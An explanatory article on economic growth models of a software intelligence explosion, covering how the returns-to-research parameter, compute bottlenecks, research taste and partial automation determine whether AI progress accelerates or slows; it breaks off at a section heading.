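# Why software feedback-loop models of AI progress switch from slowdown to explosion when returns to research cross one

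## The software feedback loop and the returns parameter

In a software feedback loop, AI systems do the research that improves AI software, and the better software then supplies more AI researchers or more capable ones. The idea dates to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines. He called the likely result an "intelligence explosion".

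Economists and AI forecasters have since expressed the idea in equations, mostly taken from the theory of economic growth. In the simplest of these, the long-run outcome depends on a single number, the returns to software research (r), which measures how much software improves when people or machines do more research on it. If r is above one, progress keeps accelerating and, in the mathematics, reaches infinity at a finite date. If r is below one, progress continues but its growth rate keeps falling. Estimates for AI software fall on both sides of one. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) put a lot of probability on r being above one but describe the uncertainty as very large.

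### How the loop runs

Developers get better AI systems by using more computing power ("compute"), which means buying more or better chips, or by improving the software. Software here covers nearly everything else: the network architecture, the training algorithm, the data, and the prompts and tools around a finished model. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, split software gains into efficiency improvements, which let a system do the same thing with less compute, and capability improvements, which let it do something new. The two overlap in practice, because a developer who halves the compute needed for training can use the savings to train a larger model.

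With a fixed stock of chips, halving the compute needed to run a model allows twice as many copies to run. If those copies can do AI research, the research workforce doubles without a new data centre, and the larger workforce then looks for the next efficiency gain. This feedback loop could run much faster than one through hardware. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can use improved software in its own research almost at once, while better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

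The AI workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has the compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). A model working on a research task of up to eight hours writes about 500,000 tokens, so this would amount to some 20 million researcher-days of work every day, with a possible tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that a system with an expert's ability would need about as much compute to run as today's systems do. But Eth and Davidson say the first systems to match experts might need thousands of seconds of computation for each second of human thought, in which case ten million of them would do the work of a few thousand people. Efficiency gains would then reduce the computation needed.

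More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the easy discoveries come first. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the second doubling instead takes three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and if the requirement keeps rising by half each time, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress slows only if the number of papers needed for a doubling more than doubles each time.

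### The law of motion

The standard equation for this contest comes from the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. Economists have since applied versions of it to particular technologies, among them computer hardware, farming and medicine. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the methods for fitting it to data and apply them to several kinds of software. For AI software it reads:

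dA/dt = δ · E^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the software level, an index of how good the software is. Modellers usually take it to mean the work done per unit of compute, so that doubling A halves the compute needed for a fixed result. E is the amount of research labour at work at a given moment, and dA/dt is the speed at which the software level rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, which is easier to think about:

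(1/A) · dA/dt = δ · E^λ · A^(−β)

The constant δ stands for the basic productivity of research. Doubling it doubles the pace at every point but does not affect whether growth speeds up or dies away.

The duplication parameter λ measures how much extra progress comes from having more researchers work at once. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. At λ = 0.5, doubling it multiplies the rate by only about 1.4, because people repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. Economists call this "stepping on toes". Many modellers cap λ at one for that reason, though Erdil and colleagues require only that it be positive and estimate its value from data.

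The difficulty parameter β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, known as the "fishing out" effect. With β = 1, each doubling of the software level halves the growth rate that a team of fixed size can sustain. With β = 0.5, each doubling cuts that rate by about 29 per cent. At β = 0 nothing gets harder, and a fixed team produces exponential growth for ever. Paul Romer's more optimistic 1990 growth model assumes β = 0. For any β above zero, steady growth requires a steadily growing research effort.

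### What r measures

The returns parameter is the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β. If research labour grows at a constant rate, as it roughly has in AI, software growth settles at the rate where the effect of adding researchers offsets the effect of problems getting harder. At that rate, λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A, so software grows r times as fast as research labour.

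Eth and Davidson define r more intuitively, as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, meaning all research done on the problem so far. At r = 2, doubling cumulative research doubles the software level twice, so a task that needed 100 chips now needs 25. At r = 0.5, cumulative research must quadruple to double the software level once. In the toy model, a paper requirement that triples with each doubling corresponds in the long run to an r of about 0.63, and a requirement that rises by half corresponds to about 1.7. This definition matches λ/β exactly when λ is one, or when research input grows at a steady exponential rate. With other values of λ and an erratic input, the two can differ.

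The theory doesn't require r to stay constant. Eth and Davidson expect it to fall towards zero as software approaches the physical limit of what a fixed stock of chips can do, and they see no good reason to think that limit is just above the level of the first fully automated researchers. A claim that r is above one therefore applies only to a particular period.

### "Foom" or "fizzle"

*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from the research institute Epoch AI, frames the central question in terms it credits to the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Suppose AI systems improve AI software by some proportion. If the research those systems produce then rises by more than that proportion, progress accelerates ("foom"). If it rises by less, progress decelerates ("fizzle"). The paper sets aside exact equality as a knife-edge case, meaning one that holds only at a single precise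 value.

The question only has this clean form under two assumptions. The first is full automation, the state in which AI does all the research labour. Eth and Davidson have in mind systems that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Chan and colleagues treat that as a serious possibility within a few years; it does not describe any company today. The second assumption is a fixed stock of compute, c. Together they make research labour proportional to the software level, E = cA, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

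dA/dt = δ · c^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate of A now varies as A^(λ−β). As the software level A rises, its growth rate increases if λ exceeds β, that is, if r exceeds one, and decreases if λ is less than β. In the first case, the solution to the equation has a vertical asymptote, so A grows without bound in finite time.

Assuming fixed compute makes an explosion harder to get, since in reality chips would probably keep accumulating. Erdil and colleagues model an economy in which research runs on capital and people reinvest what they produce. Growth there explodes when r + α is greater than one, where α is the exponent on capital in production. So the threshold for r is exactly one when compute is fixed, and other feedback loops around the research process can lower it.

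However, E = cA includes only the thinking that goes into research. AI researchers also run experiments, which use chips, and Epoch AI warns that the simple model overstates the case for an explosion if better software does little to reduce the compute those experiments need.

Whether E = cA holds depends on what A measures. If A is the efficiency of running a model, doubling it doubles the number of copies that can run, so E is proportional to A. If A is the efficiency of training, doubling it produces a more capable model instead of a second copy, and E = cA holds only if a gain in ability is worth an equal gain in headcount. Chan and colleagues call that step potentially questionable and say that nobody yet knows how to weigh the two kinds of progress in one index. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the efficiency version models a "labour explosion" and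 reveals little about intelligence itself. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter whenever that was more productive.

### Two quantities called r

The definition of r varies between papers. Erdil and colleagues, Epoch AI, and Chan and colleagues all define it as λ/β, and Eth and Davidson's r is equivalent in the standard model. Ord instead uses r for the exponent on A in the automated equation, 1 + λ − β. Both quantities exceed one exactly when λ exceeds β, so a claim that r is above one means the same under either definition, but a claim that r is 1.5 may not.

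| λ | β | Ratio λ/β | Ord's exponent 1 + λ − β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same λ/β, yet after full automation each doubling of software raises the growth rate by about 41 per cent in the first and 19 per cent in the second. The ratio determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but how quickly the growth rate changes also depends on β. If r means λ/β, as it does from here on, Ord's exponent equals 1 + β(r − 1). The exponent and r are almost equal when β is close to one, which makes it easy to miss when they have been confused. Chan and colleagues, for example, work with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give 1.39 for both.

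### Calibration, and what planners do with it

Calibrating such a model means choosing its parameters from historical data so that it can make forecasts. The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the rate at which software improved by the rate at which research effort grew. Suppose the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 12 months while research effort doubled every 18 months. Software efficiency then doubled 1.5 times per doubling of effort, so r is 1.5 and the model forecasts an explosion. If effort had doubled every nine months instead, r would be 0.75 and the model would forecast a slowdown. Erdil and colleagues consider this method a decent default for rough work, but warn that its results can differ from more rigorous estimates by a factor of three or more.

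In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) must set four inputs for a full forecast: the initial jump in speed when full automation arrives, r itself, the distance to the limits of software, and the diminishing returns to parallel labour. However much data it uses, the calibration also has to extrapolate from human researchers with a growing supply of chips to AI researchers with a constant supply. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested these equations against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates an explosion would involve.

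Whether r is above or below one matters to people planning for AI progress because their tools are designed for a certain pace. Many proposals for governing AI rely on hardware. Regulators would track where the chips are, or require safety evaluations for any system trained with more than a set amount of compute. If r is above one after full automation, developers could build far more capable systems without ever crossing that compute threshold, and Eth and Davidson argue that governments would then have to monitor research inside the companies as well. If r is below one, those rules would stay useful for longer, although progress may still be fast at first if it starts from a large automated workforce.

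The other concern is time to respond. Chan and colleagues observe that AI could speed up the design of both a virus and its vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself while people must manufacture the vaccine and give it to each recipient. Because such defences need a head start, Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before the evidence is available. They also want companies to report how they divide research spending among human staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, because better estimates of r depend on those figures.

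## Why the long-run outcome switches when returns cross one

While people do the research, software grows at a steady rate whether r is above or below 1. Research labour grows because companies hire, and software grows r times as fast. If labour grows by 20 per cent a year, software grows by 16 per cent a year at r = 0.8 and by 24 per cent at r = 1.2.

When research is fully automated and compute is fixed, research labour is proportional to the software level, so both grow at the same rate, g. Steady growth also requires software to grow r times as fast as research labour. Both conditions hold only if g = r·g, which for any positive g means r = 1. The growth rate rises over time if r is above one and falls if r is below one.

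### Solving the equation

With research labour E = cA, Jones's law of motion becomes dA/dt = δ · c^λ · A^(1+λ−β). It helps to choose units so that A = 1 at the moment of full automation, t = 0. The constant δ · c^λ is then the initial growth rate, g₀. The exponent on A exceeds one by λ − β, which is the growth-rate elasticity, ε: the percentage by which the growth rate changes when software rises by 1 per cent. Because λ = rβ, ε also equals β(r − 1), so it is positive exactly when r is above one. The equation is now:

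dA/dt = g₀ · A^(1+ε)

To solve it, collect the terms in A on one side, A^(−1−ε) dA = g₀ dt, and integrate from the starting point:

(1 − A^(−ε)) / ε = g₀ · t

Rearranging for A gives:

A(t) = (1 − ε · g₀ · t)^(−1/ε)

The growth rate at time t is g₀ · A^ε, which works out as g₀ / (1 − ε · g₀ · t). Its reciprocal is easier to read:

1/g(t) = 1/g₀ − ε · t

The left-hand side is the time software would need, at its current pace, to improve by a factor of about 2.7. That time changes by the same amount every year. If ε is positive, it falls to zero at a finite date, however small the yearly change. If ε is negative, it keeps rising forever.

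### Three regimes

In these examples, λ = 1 and software initially grows at a continuous rate of 100 per cent a year, doubling about every eight months.

If r is above one, the bracket in the solution shrinks to zero and A goes to infinity at

t* = 1/(ε · g₀)

At r = 2, for instance, β is 0.5, ε is 0.5 and t* is two years. Software grows hyperbolically, reaching 4 times its starting level after one year, 16 times after eighteen months and 64 times after twenty-one months.

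If r is exactly one, ε is zero and the equation reduces to dA/dt = g₀ · A. The solution is e^(g₀t), which grows at the constant rate g₀.

If r is below one, ε is negative, so the bracket grows with time. The solution becomes (1 + |ε| · g₀ · t)^(1/|ε|), a power of time. Software grows as the square of time at r = 2/3 and linearly at r = 0.5.

"Fizzle" is a misleading word for this last regime, because progress never stops. At r = 0.5, software gains the same amount every year. After a century it stands at 101 times its starting level and is still growing by about 1 per cent a year. For any r between 0.5 and one (with λ at one), the yearly gain keeps increasing and only the percentage growth rate falls. A nuclear chain reaction below its critical point dies out because each neutron is used up, but software improvements last, so the AI researchers already running keep working. Ord points out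 that diminishing returns of this kind cannot halt progress by themselves. That would take something the equation leaves out, such as a limit on what software can do with a given stock of chips.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, as A does in the first regime, and treats the asymptote as a date before which some unmodelled effect must take over. A hyperbola can still be the best simple description of progress up to that point. The asymptote does not come from a poor choice of index, because if A goes to infinity by t*, so does log A. Whether growth is exponential does depend on the index, since exponential growth in A is linear growth in log A.

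### The same result by counting doublings

Doubling A multiplies the growth rate by 2^ε, so the next doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. If the first takes D years, all the doublings together take:

D + D · 2^(−ε) + D · 2^(−2ε) + …

The doubling times form a geometric series. When ε is positive, each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion, and the total time is finite and equals t* = D/(1 − 2^(−ε)). When ε is zero, every doubling takes D years and the total time grows without limit. When ε is negative, each doubling takes longer than the last.

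Eth and Davidson's toy model fits this pattern. The first doubling takes two months. If the number of papers needed for a doubling rises by half each time, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total. If the number triples each time, each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last, and the total time grows without limit.

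The best-known numbers for such a series are two years, one year, six months and so on, which add up to four years. Ord credits the example to Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist. The figures appear in a 1996 essay by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Chalmers (2010) quotes in *The Singularity*. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research, measured in the researchers' own time. Once the researchers are machines running on those computers, the first doubling lets them do the next two years' work in one calendar year, and the second lets them do another two years' work in six months. Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends. Chalmers accepts that physics would cut the series short, but thinks human thought is probably nowhere near the physical limit on speed.

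Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used different figures and a fuller model. He took the cost of computing to halve every four years and assumed that this pace was proportional to the size of the computer science community, counting machines as members. When the machines match the human members in capacity, the halving time drops to two years. A constant yearly budget buys more machines as prices fall, and more machines make prices fall faster. He calculated that the equations reach infinity in 4.6 years if a year's budget could buy, at starting prices, a machine workforce equal to the human one. With a hundredth of that budget, they take 21.5 years. He didn't believe in the infinity either, writing that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He predicted only that growth would be at least hundredfold in the years before that point.

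Both versions make the strong assumption that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. This requires ε = 1, and with λ = 1 that means β = 0, so improvements never get harder to find and r is infinite. Ord notes that Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computing, has needed an ever larger research effort. If β is 0.5 instead, and the first doubling still takes two years, the series ends after 6.8 years. At β = 0.9 it takes about thirty years, and at β = 1 it never ends.

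### The knife-edge in growth theory

Economists call the exponential case a knife-edge because it holds only when ε is exactly zero. Growth eventually explodes if ε is 0.001 and dwindles if ε is −0.001.

Economists first encountered this problem in models where the researchers are human. In those models, the outcome depends on the exponent on A alone, 1 − β. Paul Romer's 1990 model sets it to exactly one, but growth fades if the exponent is slightly smaller and explodes if it is slightly larger. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) calls the objection to relying on this exact value the "linearity critique". Jones dates it to the 1960s, when it helped keep an earlier generation of such models from catching on, and finds little intuition or evidence in favour of Romer's value. Romer's earlier paper, *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth*, describes an economy whose growth rate can keep rising.

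In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) presented evidence against β being exactly zero. If β is zero, more researchers mean a permanently higher growth rate, but rich countries greatly increased their research effort over the twentieth century and their growth did not speed up to match. Jones therefore assumed that new ideas get harder to find, which makes long-run growth depend on how fast the population that supplies researchers grows.

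That change moves the knife-edge condition to another equation. Jones argues that every model of sustained exponential growth needs an exactly linear equation somewhere, including the older models that assume technology grows at a fixed rate. He puts the linearity in population, which he considers the least objectionable place, because births are proportional to the number of people. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) defend the models he criticised, arguing that endogenous growth through innovation is more general than it appears.

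Jones's solution no longer works under full automation. Software progress increases the number of AI researchers, and with compute fixed, nothing outside this loop is growing. Exponential growth then requires λ to equal β exactly, and nothing comparable to human reproduction would make them equal.

### Must growth explode or fizzle?

If r is constant and the power law holds at every software level, progress after full automation will almost certainly either explode or fizzle, because any smooth probability distribution over r gives the value one a probability of zero. Both conditions are doubtful, so the knife-edge alone doesn't justify that forecast.

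The model's long-run prediction depends on r staying constant. If r starts at 2, with λ at one, and drops below one after ten doublings, the growth rate rises 32-fold and then starts to fall, and there is no asymptote. Eth and Davidson expect some decline in r as software nears its physical limits. Returns could also rise, so a loop that slows down at first might speed up later. Jones sees no reason why research productivity should vary smoothly with the stock of ideas. One discovery can unlock many others, and progress can also stall for decades, as it has in the time it takes to travel from New York to San Francisco.

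The power law matters even if r never drops below one. Suppose the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third eight months, and the nth 2/n years. Each doubling is quicker than the one before, so r is always above one. But the sum 2 + 1 + 2/3 + 1/2 + … has no finite limit, so software never reaches infinity. It completes ten doublings in about six years, a hundred in ten and a thousand in fifteen. If the nth doubling took 2/n² years instead, all of them together would take 3.3 years. According to Ord, the roboticist Hans Moravec found the same divide in the 1990s, when he worked out that an explosion occurs if machines' speed rises with the square of their generation number, but not if it rises in proportion to that number.

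Ord gives a general test for whether progress reaches an asymptote when its speed is any positive function of the software level, dA/dt = f(A). Each small gain dA takes time dA/f(A), so the time to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upwards. A has an asymptote if that integral is finite. The integral is infinite for f(A) = A · log A, where the logarithm of A grows exponentially and so A grows as a double exponential. It is finite for f(A) = A · (log A)². The growth-rate elasticity is 1/log A in the first case and 2/log A in the second, so both stay positive but shrink towards zero. When software has improved about 22,000-fold, they are 0.1 and 0.2, and neither value alone is enough to tell whether an asymptote lies ahead. Ord concludes that returns measured over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, though he still counts a reading above the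 threshold as some evidence for one.

Ord suggests that one in-between case, A · log A, could arise if each AI researcher's productivity grew slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of AI researchers. Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because it avoids infinity. Jones describes a similar 1988 model of human history by Ronald Lee, in which the growth rate of ideas rises with the logarithm of population and income per person follows a double exponential. But Lee chose the logarithm partly because it makes the equations solvable, and his model does not capture the slowdown in population growth over the past century. Ord concedes that in the continuous equation the zone between exponential growth and an asymptote is narrow, and that duplicated effort or harder problems could easily push the loop outside it. Delays between AI generations make the zone much wider, however.

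For anyone preparing for rapid progress, the gap between this zone and an explosion hardly matters, since a thousand doublings in fifteen years would be overwhelming even if progress never became infinite at a finite date. A more useful objection is that exponential growth needs less of a coincidence than "exactly one" implies, because, as Jones notes, the equation has to be linear only in the limit, as levels become very high. Anything that caps the growth rate, such as a minimum time to train a new system, would turn an accelerating loop into an exponential one, whatever its initial r.

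### What happens as r approaches one

The date of the asymptote, t* = 1/(ε · g₀), approaches infinity as r falls towards one. The table again uses λ = 1 and an initial growth rate of 100 per cent a year, so t* is r/(r − 1) years.

| r | ε | t* | Software level when half of t* has passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 years | 4 times the start |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 3 years | 8 times |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 11 years | about 2,000 times |
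| 1.01 | 0.01 | 101 years | about 10³⁰ times |

The last column matters as much as the dates. At r = 2, software has improved a thousandfold by the time 97 per cent of t* has passed, so the timing changes little if the power law fails soon afterwards. At r = 1.01, software has already improved by a factor of 10³⁰ when only half of t* has passed. Limits on what a fixed stock of chips can do would almost certainly interrupt growth before then. When r is only slightly above one, the model therefore predicts an explosion that has little chance of happening unless r rises along the way.

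At any fixed date, the forecast changes smoothly as r crosses one. If t is held constant while ε shrinks to zero from either side, (1 − ε · g₀ · t)^(−1/ε) approaches e^(g₀t), the exponential path. The jump appears only if t goes to infinity before r approaches one, with r held on one side of one. Over a few years, paths with r on opposite sides of one can lie close together.

Growth can look exponential for a long time without being on the knife-edge. Income per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady rate for well over a century, but Jones attributes about 80 per cent of its post-war growth to rising education and a rising share of workers in research. Neither can rise for ever. He attributes only about 20 per cent to population growth, the one source that can continue indefinitely in his model. He therefore expects that growth could slow substantially at some point, though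 he cannot say when.

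## How research bottlenecks move the threshold

The threshold of r = 1 comes from a model in which AI researchers are the only input to research and can do all of it. Several models that relax one or the other of these assumptions still have a sharp threshold between acceleration and slowdown, but at a different point.

Models put the threshold at different values of r mostly because they differ in m, the percentage by which effective research effort rises when the software level A rises by 1 per cent. In the simple model m = 1, because doubling the software level doubles the number of AI researchers and research effort depends on nothing else. In general, the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λm − β), so progress accelerates when λm is greater than β, or equivalently when r is greater than 1/m. If a bottleneck halves m to 0.5, r has to exceed two, while an r somewhat below one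 is enough if another feedback loop pushes m above one.

### When experiments need chips

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give research two inputs. K is research compute, the chips that run experiments. L is cognitive labour, meaning human staff plus AI copies. Software then improves according to:

dA/dt = δ · A^(1−β) · F(K, L)^λ

F combines the two inputs into effective research effort:

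F(K, L) = [γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. Once AI can stand in for human researchers, L grows in proportion to A while K stays constant. The threshold depends on what happens to F as L becomes very large.

If σ is above one, ρ is positive and the labour term eventually becomes much larger than the compute term. F then grows in proportion to L, so m is one and the condition is the usual λ > β.

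If σ equals one, the formula becomes F = K^γ · L^(1−γ). Doubling labour multiplies effort by only 2^(1−γ), so m is 1 − γ and the condition for an explosion is (1 − γ) · λ > β. With equal weights on labour and compute, r must exceed two.

If σ is below one, ρ is negative and the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. F approaches a ceiling of γ^(1/ρ) · K, which depends only on compute. Extra researchers add almost nothing, m falls to zero, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(−β), which can keep rising only if β is negative, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a human team of constant size would then set off an explosion without AI.

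The condition for an explosion therefore changes abruptly as σ crosses one. With r = 4 and equal weights, software progress explodes at σ = 1.01 but eventually slows at σ = 0.99. This is a second threshold, in addition to the one for r, and even a very high r does not prevent the slowdown when σ is below one.

Like the threshold in r, the threshold at σ = 1 describes the long run. Below σ = 1, the growth rate can rise for a while before the compute ceiling limits it. The table uses λ = 1 and β = 0.25 (so r = 4). Labour and compute have equal weights and equal starting levels, and the human share of labour is small enough to ignore.

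| σ | Most that unlimited labour can multiply research effort by | Software level at which growth peaks | Peak growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 times the start | 1.1 times the start |
| 0.8 | 16 | 81 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.9 | 512 | about 20,000 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.95 | about 520,000 | about 1.2 billion times | 12 times |
| 1 or more | no limit | never peaks | no limit |

The acceleration is barely noticeable at σ = 0.5, but at σ = 0.95 growth keeps speeding up until software has improved a billionfold, which is further than anyone can confidently extrapolate the equation. A forecast of the first thousandfold improvement therefore depends on roughly how far σ is below one, as well as on which side of one it is.

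### Two estimates of σ that disagree

There are reasonable arguments on both sides of whether researchers can substitute for computing power. More or better researchers might design experiments more carefully, choose among them better and learn what they need from small ones. But they eventually have to test new ideas at a realistic scale, and that takes chips, however good they are.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their sample has 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They assume that each company minimizes the cost of its research, so it shifts towards whichever input becomes relatively cheaper, and a larger σ means a larger shift. They regressed the logarithm of compute per employee on the logarithm of the ratio of wages to the price of compute, and the slope is their estimate of σ.

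The estimated slope was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, labour and compute would be good substitutes, and the threshold would stay at r = 1.

As the leading models grow, a useful experiment needs more chips, so the same amount of compute allows fewer experiments near the frontier. To account for this, Whitfill and Wu then redefined the second input as research compute divided by the compute used to train a company's models, which adds training compute to the regression. The new estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra frontier experiments.

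The estimates conflict because, relative to wages, compute became much cheaper while frontier-scale experiments became more expensive. Over the decade, wages became a smaller share of research costs. If we use the price of compute, spending moved towards the input that was getting cheaper, as happens with substitutes. If we use the cost of a frontier-scale experiment, spending moved towards the input that was getting more expensive, as happens with complements.

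Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two. The data behind the higher estimate are relatively better, but if that version were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the slope, and it clearly did. The lower estimate has a worse problem, because companies rarely publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they concede that the estimate could be badly wrong. The fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which is probably much of the reason that version explains 98 per cent of the variation.

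Other inputs are rough too. The headcounts mix researchers with sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

Even a clean estimate of σ would have to be extrapolated far beyond the data. Compute per employee rose over the sample period, but in a software explosion the number of AI researchers would multiply while the stock of chips stayed constant, so compute per researcher would fall far below anything in the sample. The three conditions depend on the value of σ at those low levels.

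### Better judgement from the same experiments

The compute ceiling assumes that AI researchers are no better than people at learning from an experiment. Whitfill and Wu allow for researchers who extrapolate from small experiments to large ones, which multiplies the number of useful experiments a given stock of chips can support. They note that a constant multiplier does not affect their conditions. If the multiplier rose with the software level, the ceiling would rise as well.

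A rising ceiling of this kind is the main driver in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model calculates research effort by multiplying the rate at which a project gets through experiments by its "research taste", meaning skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding speeds up the experiments, but it matters less as the project runs short of chips. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable without requiring extra chips.

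The group calls its explosive case a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of AI capabilities come faster than the last. Suppose taste doubles m times for each doubling of the software level A, while the rate of experiments stays flat. Research effort enters the group's law of motion with an exponent of one, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(m − β), and growth accelerates only if m > β. At β = 0.5, for example, each doubling of software has to raise taste by more than about 41 per cent.

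This condition closely resembles the one Whitfill and Wu derive for σ below one. They require β to be below zero, and with improving taste it must be below m instead. Their objection to a negative β also no longer applies, because better software doesn't improve a human team's taste, so people working alone would not set off an explosion.

The rate at which AI's research taste improves is much harder to establish than the rate at which software becomes more efficient. The group says that only some of its parameter values are grounded in data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. One of its forecasters trusts the model's forecasts of takeoff speed less than its forecasts of when coding will be automated. The model's simulations range from a takeoff lasting months to an explosion that fizzles out until more compute arrives. Another forecaster in the group thinks the model may overstate the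 compute bottleneck, because a project with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

### When AI can do only some of the work

Jones's equation counts researchers in interchangeable units, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli divides research into a continuum of tasks and separates two kinds of progress.

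Efficiency, the research output that AI gets from a unit of compute on tasks it can already do, rises as A^η. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and the share that only humans can do shrinks as A^(−μ). The human staff and the stock of chips stay constant, and in this model the chips only run AI researchers.

Two limits on research effort follow.

One limit on research effort is the size of the workforce, which is the human staff plus the AI researchers, counted in human equivalents. If the number of chips stays constant, the number of AI researchers grows as A^η.

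Tasks that only people can do also limit research effort. Suppose AI labour were unlimited but people still had to do a tenth of the tasks. The staff would concentrate on that tenth, so each of those tasks would get ten times as much human labour as before. If tasks could not substitute for one another at all, research effort would reach at most ten times what the staff could do alone. If they could substitute to some extent, abundant AI work on the other tasks would raise this ceiling. In general, the ceiling is what the staff could do alone divided by s^(1/(1 − σ)), where s is the human-only share of tasks and σ here measures substitution between tasks. At σ = 0.5, a human-only share of a tenth allows a hundredfold increase, and a share of a hundredth allows a ten-thousandfold increase. Because the share shrinks as A^(−μ), the ceiling rises as A^(μ/(1−σ)).

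Tadepalli assumes that σ is below one, so the scarcer kind of work holds back the whole. In the long run research effort grows at the slower of the two rates, and m is the smaller of η and μ/(1 − σ). Putting each into λm > β gives two conditions, which he writes as returns:

r_E = λη/β > 1 (efficiency)

r_C = λμ/((1 − σ) · β) > 1 (capability)

An explosion requires both r_E and r_C to exceed one. The growth-rate elasticity settles at β(r* − 1), where r* is the smaller of the two. This is the simple model's formula with r* in place of r, so growth still settles at a constant rate only when r* is exactly one.

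Suppose λ = 1, β = 0.5 and σ = 0.5. If η = 1 and μ = 0.2, r_E is 2 and r_C is 0.8, so progress eventually slows. Doubling η raises r_E to 4 but does not change the long-run outcome, because AI researchers are already abundant and the remaining human tasks limit the rate of progress. Economists call this the Baumol effect. As some activities become more productive, those that lag behind take up a growing share of total cost and limit overall growth.

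Now suppose instead that capability improves faster than efficiency, with η = 0.4 and μ = 1. Then r_C is 4 and r_E is 0.8, and progress slows again. AI systems keep learning new research tasks, but the same chips have to cover more of them, and the AI workforce grows too slowly to offset the rising difficulty of research. No amount of versatility can make up for a lack of efficiency gains, which Tadepalli compares to population growth in Jones's model.

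The model never reaches full automation, and an explosion depends on how quickly the share of tasks left to people shrinks. Tadepalli counts this dependence as an advantage, since the pace of automation is observable today. If AI did take over every task, human work would no longer limit progress, and only the efficiency condition would remain. When A is measured as the efficiency of running AI systems, η is one and that condition is r > 1. But Tadepalli warns that analysing full automation properly would take a different model.

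Tadepalli's σ describes substitution between research tasks, while Whitfill and Wu's describes substitution between cognitive labour and experiment compute, so neither of their estimates, 2.58 and −0.10, can be put directly into his formula. His model leaves out experiment compute, so a research programme that met both of his conditions could still hit the compute ceiling.

In his model, r_C rises smoothly as σ rises towards one, until only the efficiency condition matters. The change is smooth because the human bottleneck keeps shrinking as software improves. Whitfill and Wu get a jump because their scarce input, research compute, never grows.

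In Tadepalli's calibration, efficiency is the more likely of the two to hold progress back. That result depends on how he sorts improvements. When an AI system does a task better for the same compute, he counts the gain as efficiency, even when the system surpasses the best human researchers. He therefore still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a single task. He set out to avoid that assumption, though it is easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole. His framework does not cover an explosion through superhuman research taste, as in the AI Futures model.

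### A limit on working in parallel

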